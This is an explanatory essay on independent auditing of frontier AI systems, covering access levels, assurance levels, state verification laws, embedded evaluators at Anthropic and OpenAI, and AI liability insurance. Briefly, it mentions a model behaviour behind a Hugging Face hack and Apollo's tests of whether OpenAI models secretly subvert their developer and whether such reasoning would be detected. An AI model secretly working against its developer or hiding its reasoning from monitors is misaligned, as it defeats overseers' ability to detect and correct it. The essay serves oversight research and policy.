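An audit finding can be no better than the evidence the auditor saw. The bank can test the vendor's agent as often as it likes, but it can't see how the developer trained the underlying model, the results of the developer's own tests, or whether its staff already use a more powerful version. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the evidence inside the companies that build the most capable models and publish a conclusion that the bank can rely on.

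Advocates of independent audits argue that publishing the evidence couldn't replace an audit, because much of it has to stay secret. A developer that explained exactly how its filters recognise a request for help with a nerve agent would help people get around them, and its training methods are valuable to rivals. Yet the developer is a poor judge of its own safety. Managers who want to release a model may press the safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early, and close colleagues may stop voicing doubts. Customers, investors and insurers can't each send in their own experts, but they could all use one auditor's conclusion.

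Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing usually comes too late. Testers who saw only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the hack of Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo now works as an assessor inside OpenAI, so it gains from this argument. But testers who arrive just before release can't observe what a model did inside the company in the months before.

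### Seven levels of access

Koshiyama and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to a model, each of which allows every test possible at the levels below it. The bank's loan-scoring tool can illustrate them, with invented findings:

| Level | What the auditor gets | A finding that first becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and completed checklists | The developer has no record of testing for bias |
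| 2. Model | The ability to submit made-up applications | Rewording a job title turns a rejection into an approval |
| 3. Inputs | The real applications used in training | The tool approves 76% of older applicants and 62% of younger ones |
| 4. Outcomes | Records of who repaid | The tool approves reliable borrowers equally often in both age groups |
| 5. Parameters | The ability to adjust the tool's internal settings | A tiny adjustment reverses one decision in ten |
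| 6. Learning goal | What the developer trained the tool to optimise | The goal was interest income, so the tool favours slow payers |
| 7. "White-box" | The model's design and full development history | The developer rejected a more stable design that was just as accurate |

An extra level of access can change an auditor's conclusion. Suppose the records cover 1,000 older borrowers, of whom 800 repaid, and 1,000 younger ones, of whom 600 did. An auditor at level 3 runs all the applications through the tool, which approves 760 older people and 620 younger ones, and this looks like bias. At level 4 the auditor also sees who repaid, and finds that in both groups the tool approves 90% of those who did and 20% of those who didn't. The gap in approvals may still be unlawful, but the tool isn't turning away reliable young borrowers more often than reliable older ones.

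Koshiyama and colleagues think level 7 access suits internal auditors and in-house consultants better than outsiders, who would need agreements on confidentiality, data and intellectual property. They think level 6 is enough for an almost accurate picture. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to have full access at their higher levels of assurance, partly because they have different systems in mind. A loan model has a defined input and, eventually, a right answer. A general-purpose model can do tasks as different as writing software and discussing a rash, so no developer can give auditors a single set of correct answers for everything it does.

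The seven levels also describe access to a single model. An auditor with white-box access to the model a developer chose to show may learn nothing about a more dangerous model the developer has not shown.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor is right about a part but wrong about the whole. An audit may cover the public product but miss an internal version with fewer safeguards. The developer may loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help somebody who splits the request across several. The company may guard its public service well but keep the model's weights on a poorly protected server. Auditors should therefore examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

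An AI Assurance Level (AAL) shows how far an audit has gone towards ruling out such errors. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | One system, with and without some safeguards, plus selected documents and staff | Most of what the company states about itself |
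| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, samples of training logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
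| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the chips, the logging system and the premises, at short notice | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor could miss an ability that takes more skill to bring out, and would not know about a model the company hadn't mentioned. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, which can reveal that it published only its best results. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers use.

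Neither level protects much against a company that lies. Suppose a developer has done 200 training runs and wants to hide one. An auditor who picks 20 at random from a complete list has a 10% chance of picking that run. If the developer leaves it off the list, the auditor can examine all the other 199 and never find it.

AAL-3 checks for hidden training runs by accounting for computing power. A developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the logs account for only 6.5 million, someone has to explain the other 700,000, which could be idle time or a hidden training run. But a developer willing to hide a run may also be willing to falsify the logs, so at AAL-4 several teams with no shared dependencies would check the monitoring itself, using tamper-evident logs, tests on samples of hardware, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

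The top level has to rule out material deception because rival governments might rely on it. A bank can reasonably assume that a developer isn't forging its logs, but if the United States and China agreed on safety rules for AI, each might expect the other to cheat whenever it could. An audit that depended on good faith would then be useless to both. Brundage and colleagues think domestic regulators may eventually need the same certainty if models become dangerous enough.

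In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but described both dates as uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

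### A framework tried on two systems

The AALs don't give auditors a list of questions to ask. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried to supply one for AI systems in general. They first looked for gaps in existing tools and drew up five requirements. An assessment should cover both how people built a system and what it does. It should follow the system from the first proposal through to monitoring, and include the people the system affects as well as its engineers. It should also give assessors clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations and be backed by evidence that it works.

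The researchers then built a prototype with four parts. A matrix shows who is responsible for what at each stage, and an interview guide lists questions for each of those people. A rubric sets out how to grade the work and its results against good practice, and a report template is modelled on business accounting.

Kim and colleagues applied the prototype to two systems already in use, a tool that tags documents at a large private company and one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, works in different organisations, and finds problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need to be able to adapt the framework and that the timing of an assessment matters.

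A test this small can show that assessors are able to complete the process and that it produces useful findings, but not how much they missed. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as a causal link between using an approach and getting the desired result, which two trials with no comparison can't establish. The research team ran both trials itself, so nobody knows whether other assessors with the same materials would reach the same findings. The interviews are even weaker evidence about the wider profession. Even if the six experts were a random sample and had all approved of the framework without reservation, up to 39% of their peers could still disapprove (the 95% upper bound). Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

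Two features of the design also weaken its independence. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that builds and runs a system as a third party, so an employee from another department could qualify. An assessor who recommends improvements may also have to judge the results later, a conflict that certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 must avoid.

Researchers could run a better test fairly cheaply by planting ten faults in a system, having several teams assess it separately, some with the framework and some without, and counting the faults each team finds.

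### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, started by reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports. For METR's review of a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, Anthropic provided unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues, who include three METR staff, count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of a later report on catastrophic risk from models that automate research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

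On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should see the unpublished information and share reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

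METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

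Lam and colleagues accept partial disclosure as long as readers get what they need to understand the result. METR's readers know the conclusion and roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This is a loss because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Inside access has also exposed a misleading public statement. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that calling the figure about two would have been more informative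 than calling it below two. Anthropic's sentence was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. But most readers would have imagined something well short of double. Nobody could have discovered the difference by testing Claude, only by reading both versions, so this episode is better evidence for giving outsiders inside access than anything in the Carnegie Mellon trials.

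A committee of the House of Commons then asked about the redactions in METR's November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside testing as a protection against blind spots. On 16 November 2026 the company went further and signed agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms.

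Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that tough tests don't provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts, and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

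OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule should keep rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep out an engineer's remark that somebody skipped a test if no document records it.

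Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. The criticism seems fair, because each assessor works within an agreed scope. Apollo's assignment looks most like AAL-2, since it lasts months and covers models and records that OpenAI selects. METR's access at Anthropic may come closer to AAL-3, but at that level an oversight body should also receive the unredacted report, and Anthropic has refused to send it to the committee that requested it.

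### Secrets, scarce experts and permission

Giving auditors access to a company's secrets gives thieves more people to bribe or hack. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the danger by working on the company's premises and equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, so that documents never leave. Companies considering a merger already let small, separate teams study each other's secrets this way. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that no customer used.

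These precautions don't stop an assessor from remembering what it learns, and METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR could use a separate team for each company, but it would then be less able to spot a good safeguard at one and recommend it to the other, which Brundage and colleagues see as an advantage of outside auditors.

The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't, partly because METR has too few staff. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in roughly six months to August 2026. But many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let a developer's recent employees take narrow technical roles under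 someone else. They also expect specialist firms to work together under one lead auditor. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would at least let less experienced auditors do the routine work.

Because the field is small, auditors and developers also know each other. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. This problem would remain even if someone other than the developer paid for every audit.

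Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Supporters can reply that a company that expelled its auditors would be admitting it had something to hide. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Anthropic has also tolerated some criticism, giving METR more access five months after METR found fault with its February risk report. So far, however, METR's published criticisms have concerned how Anthropic describes risk. The arrangement will face a much harder test when an assessor wants to publish something that could block a major release.

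Adverse inferences also do nothing about findings that a company reads and ignores. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about development. On the four tests of accountability, inside access greatly improves the evidence, but it doesn't create a body that can demand that evidence or impose a consequence. Brundage and colleagues would give that role to public authorities, which would set minimum standards for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent or misleading audits. They would leave the auditing itself to private organisations, both to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI and because governments struggle to hire enough experts.

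## The case for verification bodies approved by the state

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic lets it, and no public authority decided that METR was competent for the job. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want governments to make that decision. A government would set the outcome that an AI system has to achieve and approve private bodies to check whether systems achieve it. The private bodies would compete to develop the best methods of checking. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would then be separate. (Fathom is a nonprofit that has promoted IVOs in several states. It says it takes no money from corporations.)

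The idea draws heavily on the work of Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and other scholars of "regulatory markets", who proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. Hadfield has also welcomed a voluntary version in Connecticut. In a statement released by Fathom, she describes companies opting in for the benefits of verification.

Like the Certification Working Group, supporters want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they doubt that governments can do the technical work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has $15 million a year. That is far less than METR's recent funding commitments. The same document calls private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

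Suppose a state decides that an agent advising hospital patients may miss at most one emergency in 1,000. One verifier pays nurses to write test conversations. Another uses a language model to imitate frightened patients who describe their symptoms badly, and finds more faults for less money. If customers want the faults in their agents found, the second verifier wins business, and no legislator had to think of its method. A law that required tests written by nurses would have excluded the second verifier.

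### One product's path through Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) describes the process in more detail than the other state laws on IVOs. Its pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Suppose a verifier wants to assess the vendor's hospital agent.

The verifier first applies to the state's Department of Consumer Protection. It names the harm it wants to prevent, in this case injury to patients whose emergencies the agent fails to recognise. It then proposes an acceptable level of risk, a way to measure it, a target and the data behind the target. It must also describe its methods, its staff, its policies on conflicts of interest and how it will keep checking the agent. The department can approve at most five verifiers.

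Under the act, the verifier proposes the safety goals and the department approves them, although Fathom describes the state as setting them. The act names only broad aims, such as preventing personal injury and property damage. Five verifiers could therefore propose five different pass marks for the same harm, and the department would have to decide which were too lenient. It has to do this "within available appropriations" while also taking on new duties over vape shops and concert tickets under the same act.

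Once approved, the verifier carries out its plan. If the agent handled 3,000 realistic test emergencies without a miss, that would support a target of at most one miss in 1,000 with about 95% confidence. The vendor can then advertise that its agent passed. If the vendor makes a material change to the agent's model, training data or intended use, the verifier has to reassess the agent and, if necessary, suspend the verification. This rule refers to changes made by the participating company, so it may not cover an update by the developer of the underlying model.

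The verifier shares data with the department and reports to it every year. The department's commissioner can suspend or revoke approval if the verifier isn't independent, if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if keeping it in the pilot isn't in the public interest. The commissioner can also do so if a verified model causes the harm that the verifier was meant to prevent and this reveals a material flaw in the verifier's methods. One missed heart attack wouldn't necessarily reveal such a flaw, since the pass mark allows for a few. But if the verifier had never tested patients who described pain in the jaw instead of the chest, the commissioner would have good grounds to act. This rule about harm is the most promising part of the pilot, because it makes a verifier's business depend partly on what happens to patients.

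### California, Illinois, Virginia and Congress

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate IVOs. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the IVO's conclusions. Each year, the IVO must report on its methods, governance and funding, but it need not report what it found in the AI systems it assessed. The agency must also write procedures for removing IVOs for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

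The second law, whose successive versions appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers more auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law. They must tell the client what they couldn't examine. They can't audit their own work or assign anyone who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only during the audit, so they could accept a job with the client as soon as it ends.

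Registration mainly requires disclosure. Auditors list their certifications and explain which standards they use, but the law does not require an exam. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from some of the requirements, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

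Illinois, by contrast, will require large frontier developers to have an audit every year from 2028, but the state won't approve the auditors. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The attorney general sees only a version with the developer's chosen redactions, although the developer must keep the original for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

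Virginia has only ordered a study. Its bill began as a licensing scheme, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026), but the final act, reproduced in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme would be feasible. The commission's report is due by 1 November 2026, according to PRIA. The act does not require anyone to undergo an assessment, so there is no verifier, assessment report or penalty to compare.

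The Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would have CAISI license IVOs and require every large frontier developer to hire one. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, as in Illinois. Because a developer can fully follow a weak framework, the IVO would also check whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

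| | Who must be assessed | By whom | Against what | Who sees the full report | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | An IVO designated by the state | Benchmarks and methods the IVO puts forward | The law doesn't specify | No penalty under this law |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | A registered auditor | State law, using recognised standards where they exist | The audited company | The auditor suggests remedies where appropriate; no penalty for the company under this law |
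| Connecticut | Nobody; companies volunteer | One of up to five approved IVOs | Risk levels the IVO proposed and the state approved | The act doesn't specify, but the state receives data and yearly reports | The IVO requires corrections, or suspends or revokes verification |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor the developer hires | The law's rules on frameworks, including following one's own | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted version | Up to $1 million for breaking the law, then up to $3 million |
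| Federal draft | Large frontier developers | An IVO licensed by CAISI | The developer's framework and an acceptable level of catastrophic risk | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask | Referral to attorneys general, with fines or a court order possible |

Under the federal draft, a developer that broke its own framework could face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the draft doesn't clearly state what happens if the IVO finds the developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalise a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but one that complied might be free to ignore the auditor's advice. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix this.

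Fathom views the draft more favorably because attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Fathom reports that Anthropic would go further and let the government block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. Anthropic's version best meets the fourth test of accountability (with what consequence?), but it would also give the government great power over companies based on tests that are still immature.

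The draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office lists the Illinois act among the laws the draft would replace with federal rules. But ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to leave committee.

### Protection in lawsuits

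Companies need a reason to pay for voluntary verification, and an earlier version of SB 813 offered a substantial one. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption.

Suppose the hospital agent tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Thursday, and the patient has a heart attack and sues the vendor. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the vendor was careless. Under the earlier bill, the patient would also have had to overcome the legal protection that the certificate gave the vendor, probably with test records and internal messages that the vendor holds.

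By June 2026, the bill no longer contained the presumption. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, as long as the auditor followed a standard identified by the state. The jury can hear that the vendor passed and decide how much that matters. The vendor gains little from this, since a court might well have allowed the evidence anyway.

Connecticut gives verified companies a narrower benefit. The vendor could tell the jury about its verification in the heart attack case, because recognising emergencies was within the scope the state approved. It couldn't if the agent had recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, because the verifier never tested the agent's advice on doses. It also couldn't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. A company loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make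 the corrections the verifier required.

The best argument for stronger protection is that verification can otherwise make a company's legal position worse. The vendor pays someone to look for faults, and a patient's lawyer may later use the report against it. Fathom lists "market advantage, legal clarity, and access to insurance" as the incentives that should attract volunteers. A known standard also lets the vendor know in advance how much care is enough. Without one, a jury that has just heard about a terrible injury may think any missing precaution was obvious.

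However, a presumption makes the injured patient bear much of the loss from the verifier's mistakes. A certificate describes how a system performed in general, but the court has to decide what the vendor knew and did about a particular fault. If the vendor's engineers had read ten complaints about chest pain and ignored them, it would hardly matter that the agent had passed a test the previous spring. The presumption would also reward companies for finding a lenient verifier, because every certificate would give the same protection.

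Connecticut's rule is better because it ties the benefit to the risk the verifier checked, but it may not attract many companies. A verifier could specialise in data privacy, which the pilot also covers, but its clients could use the result only in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after its start. By then it should know how many companies have volunteered, but few lawsuits are likely to have tested the rule.

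### The objection that standards should come first

Fathom sponsored SB 813, and various technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Business groups also opposed the auditor register. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce's witness called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" at a hearing. The witness argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards and any professional framework for judging auditors, so a register would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The British government had a similar reason for not starting by accrediting assessment firms.

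The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, replied that business couldn't work without audited accounts and that registered AI auditors could provide the same kind of confidence. This comparison partly supports the Chamber's position, because financial auditors check figures prepared under detailed rules, and AI auditors mostly have no such rules to rely on.

The timetable is a better answer to the Chamber's objection. Legislators postponed the register from 2027 to 2029, a year after the state must settle its criteria for IVOs, and the agency has to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. But AB 1405 requires recognised standards only where suitable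 ones exist. If none exist by 2029, registered auditors can still sell audits, and the Chamber will have been at least partly right.

### Verifiers who compete by being lenient

A more serious worry is that companies will choose the most lenient verifier, as companies in other industries have sometimes done with auditors. Bullock expects this in Illinois, where the developer picks and pays the auditor and the law requires only "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted standards. California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove the problem, because a verifier still loses next year's fee if a disappointed client goes elsewhere.

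In theory, the state prevents this by setting the required outcome, so that verifiers compete only over how to measure it. But Connecticut lets verifiers propose the pass mark. As of June 2026, SB 813 would have created a commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding safety standard for AI systems. The final law drops the commission and tells the agency to identify standards with help from working groups. If the state doesn't set the pass mark, a verifier can attract customers by choosing an easier one.

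Supporters can also point out that a lenient verifier risks losing its approval. That threat works only if officials can recognise leniency, for example by retesting a sample of the systems a verifier has passed. Bullock doubts that Illinois has the capacity to run a technically demanding audit programme for companies based elsewhere. He prefers federal rules on conflicts of interest, auditors' funding and the minimum content of an audit. The federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but Bullock concedes that the Commerce Department, which would oversee it, might not make this a priority.

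The draft would also make verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which weakens one reason for them to be strict. There is a case for some immunity, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier and few would take the work at that risk. But blanket immunity would protect careless verifiers as well as unlucky ones, and the main deterrent to carelessness would then be the loss of their licence.

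Fathom itself accepts that competition has limits. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and thinks a competitive market is better suited to voluntary checks. The argument that rival verifiers will invent better methods is therefore weakest for the most dangerous systems. Anthropic's proposals include pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. California, Connecticut and Illinois have not gone that far, and companies in all three states still choose who checks them.

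## The case for insurance as a check on AI risk

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them pick their own safety auditors. Insurers would then risk their own capital whenever they judge how safe a developer is. An insurer that covers a dangerous agent has to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier that passes the same agent may lose a client or its licence.

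Supporters expect insurance to help both before and after an accident. Before covering a vendor's AI agent, an insurer has reason to ask for test results and logs, and to refuse cover if the vendor won't supply them. It can also charge a careful vendor a lower premium every year, whereas a lawsuit punishes a careless one only after somebody has been harmed. If the agent causes harm, the victim can collect from the insurer even if the vendor can't pay, for example because it has £200,000 in the bank and faces a £1 million judgment.

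*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) makes the most detailed case. It argues that firms which test and audit AI have too little money at stake in the risks they assess, and that insurers could supply the missing incentive by deciding whose assessments to rely on. Many of the contributors would gain if companies bought more AI insurance. Four, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, though the paper discloses only three. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the broker Aon.

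AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of American economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. This figure deserves particular caution because it depends on AIUC's own assumption about how much insurance matters. AIUC took an International Monetary Fund forecast of how much AI would add to output, scaled it by an index of how ready the country is for AI, and then chose how much good or bad insurance would change that index.

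Insurance does well on the fourth test of accountability (with what consequence?), because a bad answer can immediately cost the vendor money. It does less well on the second (to whom?), because the insurer asks its questions in private, to protect its own money, and needn't tell the bank's customers what it learned. Trout and colleagues themselves cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

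### What a policy pays for

Suppose the bank's agent promises 10,000 customers a £50 refund they aren't owed. If the bank pays, it loses £500,000 and needs first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. If the bank refuses and the customers sue, it needs liability cover, which pays damages to others and usually the legal costs too. (Air Canada lost a case like this and had to honour a discount its chatbot had invented.) If the bank then demands the money from the vendor, the vendor needs its own liability cover.

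Suppose the vendor has a liability policy with a deductible of £10,000 per loss and a limit of £400,000 a year. If it faces a £500,000 loss, the vendor pays the first £10,000, the insurer pays the next £400,000, and the vendor pays the remaining £90,000. The deductible gives the vendor a reason to prevent small losses, and the limit caps the insurer's losses under the policy.

This assumes that the refunds count as one loss. If they count as 10,000 losses of £50, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. A policy's aggregation clause sets out when related losses count as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should state, for example, whether similar false answers from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

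An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from a policy. The vendor's insurer might exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, since one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. The vendor and the insurer would then have to work out whether the model or the vendor's own instructions had caused the false promises.

Most cover for AI today is silent. Companies typically rely on a mix of cyber, technology, directors' and general liability policies, and the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that insurers designed none of these with AI in mind. The insurer Chubb warns that one AI incident may trigger several policies at once. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

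Silent cover may compensate victims, but it does little to make anyone more careful. An insurer that doesn't know it has covered the vendor's agent won't ask for test results or offer a discount for good ones. Two surveys suggest that insurers aren't asking enough. In one, nearly half of the underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and on what terms) in the Lloyd's of London market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so some of the gap may reflect underwriters choosing better clients.

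A few firms sell affirmative cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per organisation, according to FFNews' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M*. Testudo offers American companies up to $8.5 million, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million (Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). These sums would be ample for the vendor, but Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much.

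### The eight parts of the "insurance stack"

Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they first build what the paper calls an insurance stack. It has eight parts, and some of them hardly exist yet:

| Part | What it is for | What existed by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Learning how often agents fail and what failures cost | Public databases that rarely give costs, and some brokers' own data; no shared database for insurers |
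| Catastrophe models | Estimating the losses when one fault affects many policyholders | Models of cyberattacks and cloud failures, but no full equivalents for AI |
| Standards | Setting out which safeguards a vendor should have | Several, including ISO/IEC 42001, a US government framework and AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Contract design | Defining which AI losses a policy covers | Common American wording for exclusions; affirmative policies with inconsistent terms |
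| Risk selection | Deciding whom to insure | Questionnaires, audits and technical tests, mostly labour-intensive; no common scoring system |
| Pricing | Setting the premium | Test results and the cost of similar human errors; no mature claims statistics |
| Monitoring | Checking the agent while the policy runs | Quarterly tests under AIUC-1; data feeds from model developers are mainly a proposal |
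| Incident response and claims | Limiting the damage, finding the cause and paying valid claims | Lawyers and investigators who handle cyber incidents, but few specialists in stopping a faulty agent |

The missing parts weaken the ones that exist. For example, an insurer that wants to use an exclusion for faults in the underlying model needs a standard that requires logs. To apply the exclusion to the false refunds, the insurer's claims adjuster would run the customers' messages through the model without the vendor's software, then check the vendor's instructions and the documents the agent had looked up. If the vendor kept no logs, the adjuster couldn't do this, and the two companies would argue over the exclusion with no way to settle it.

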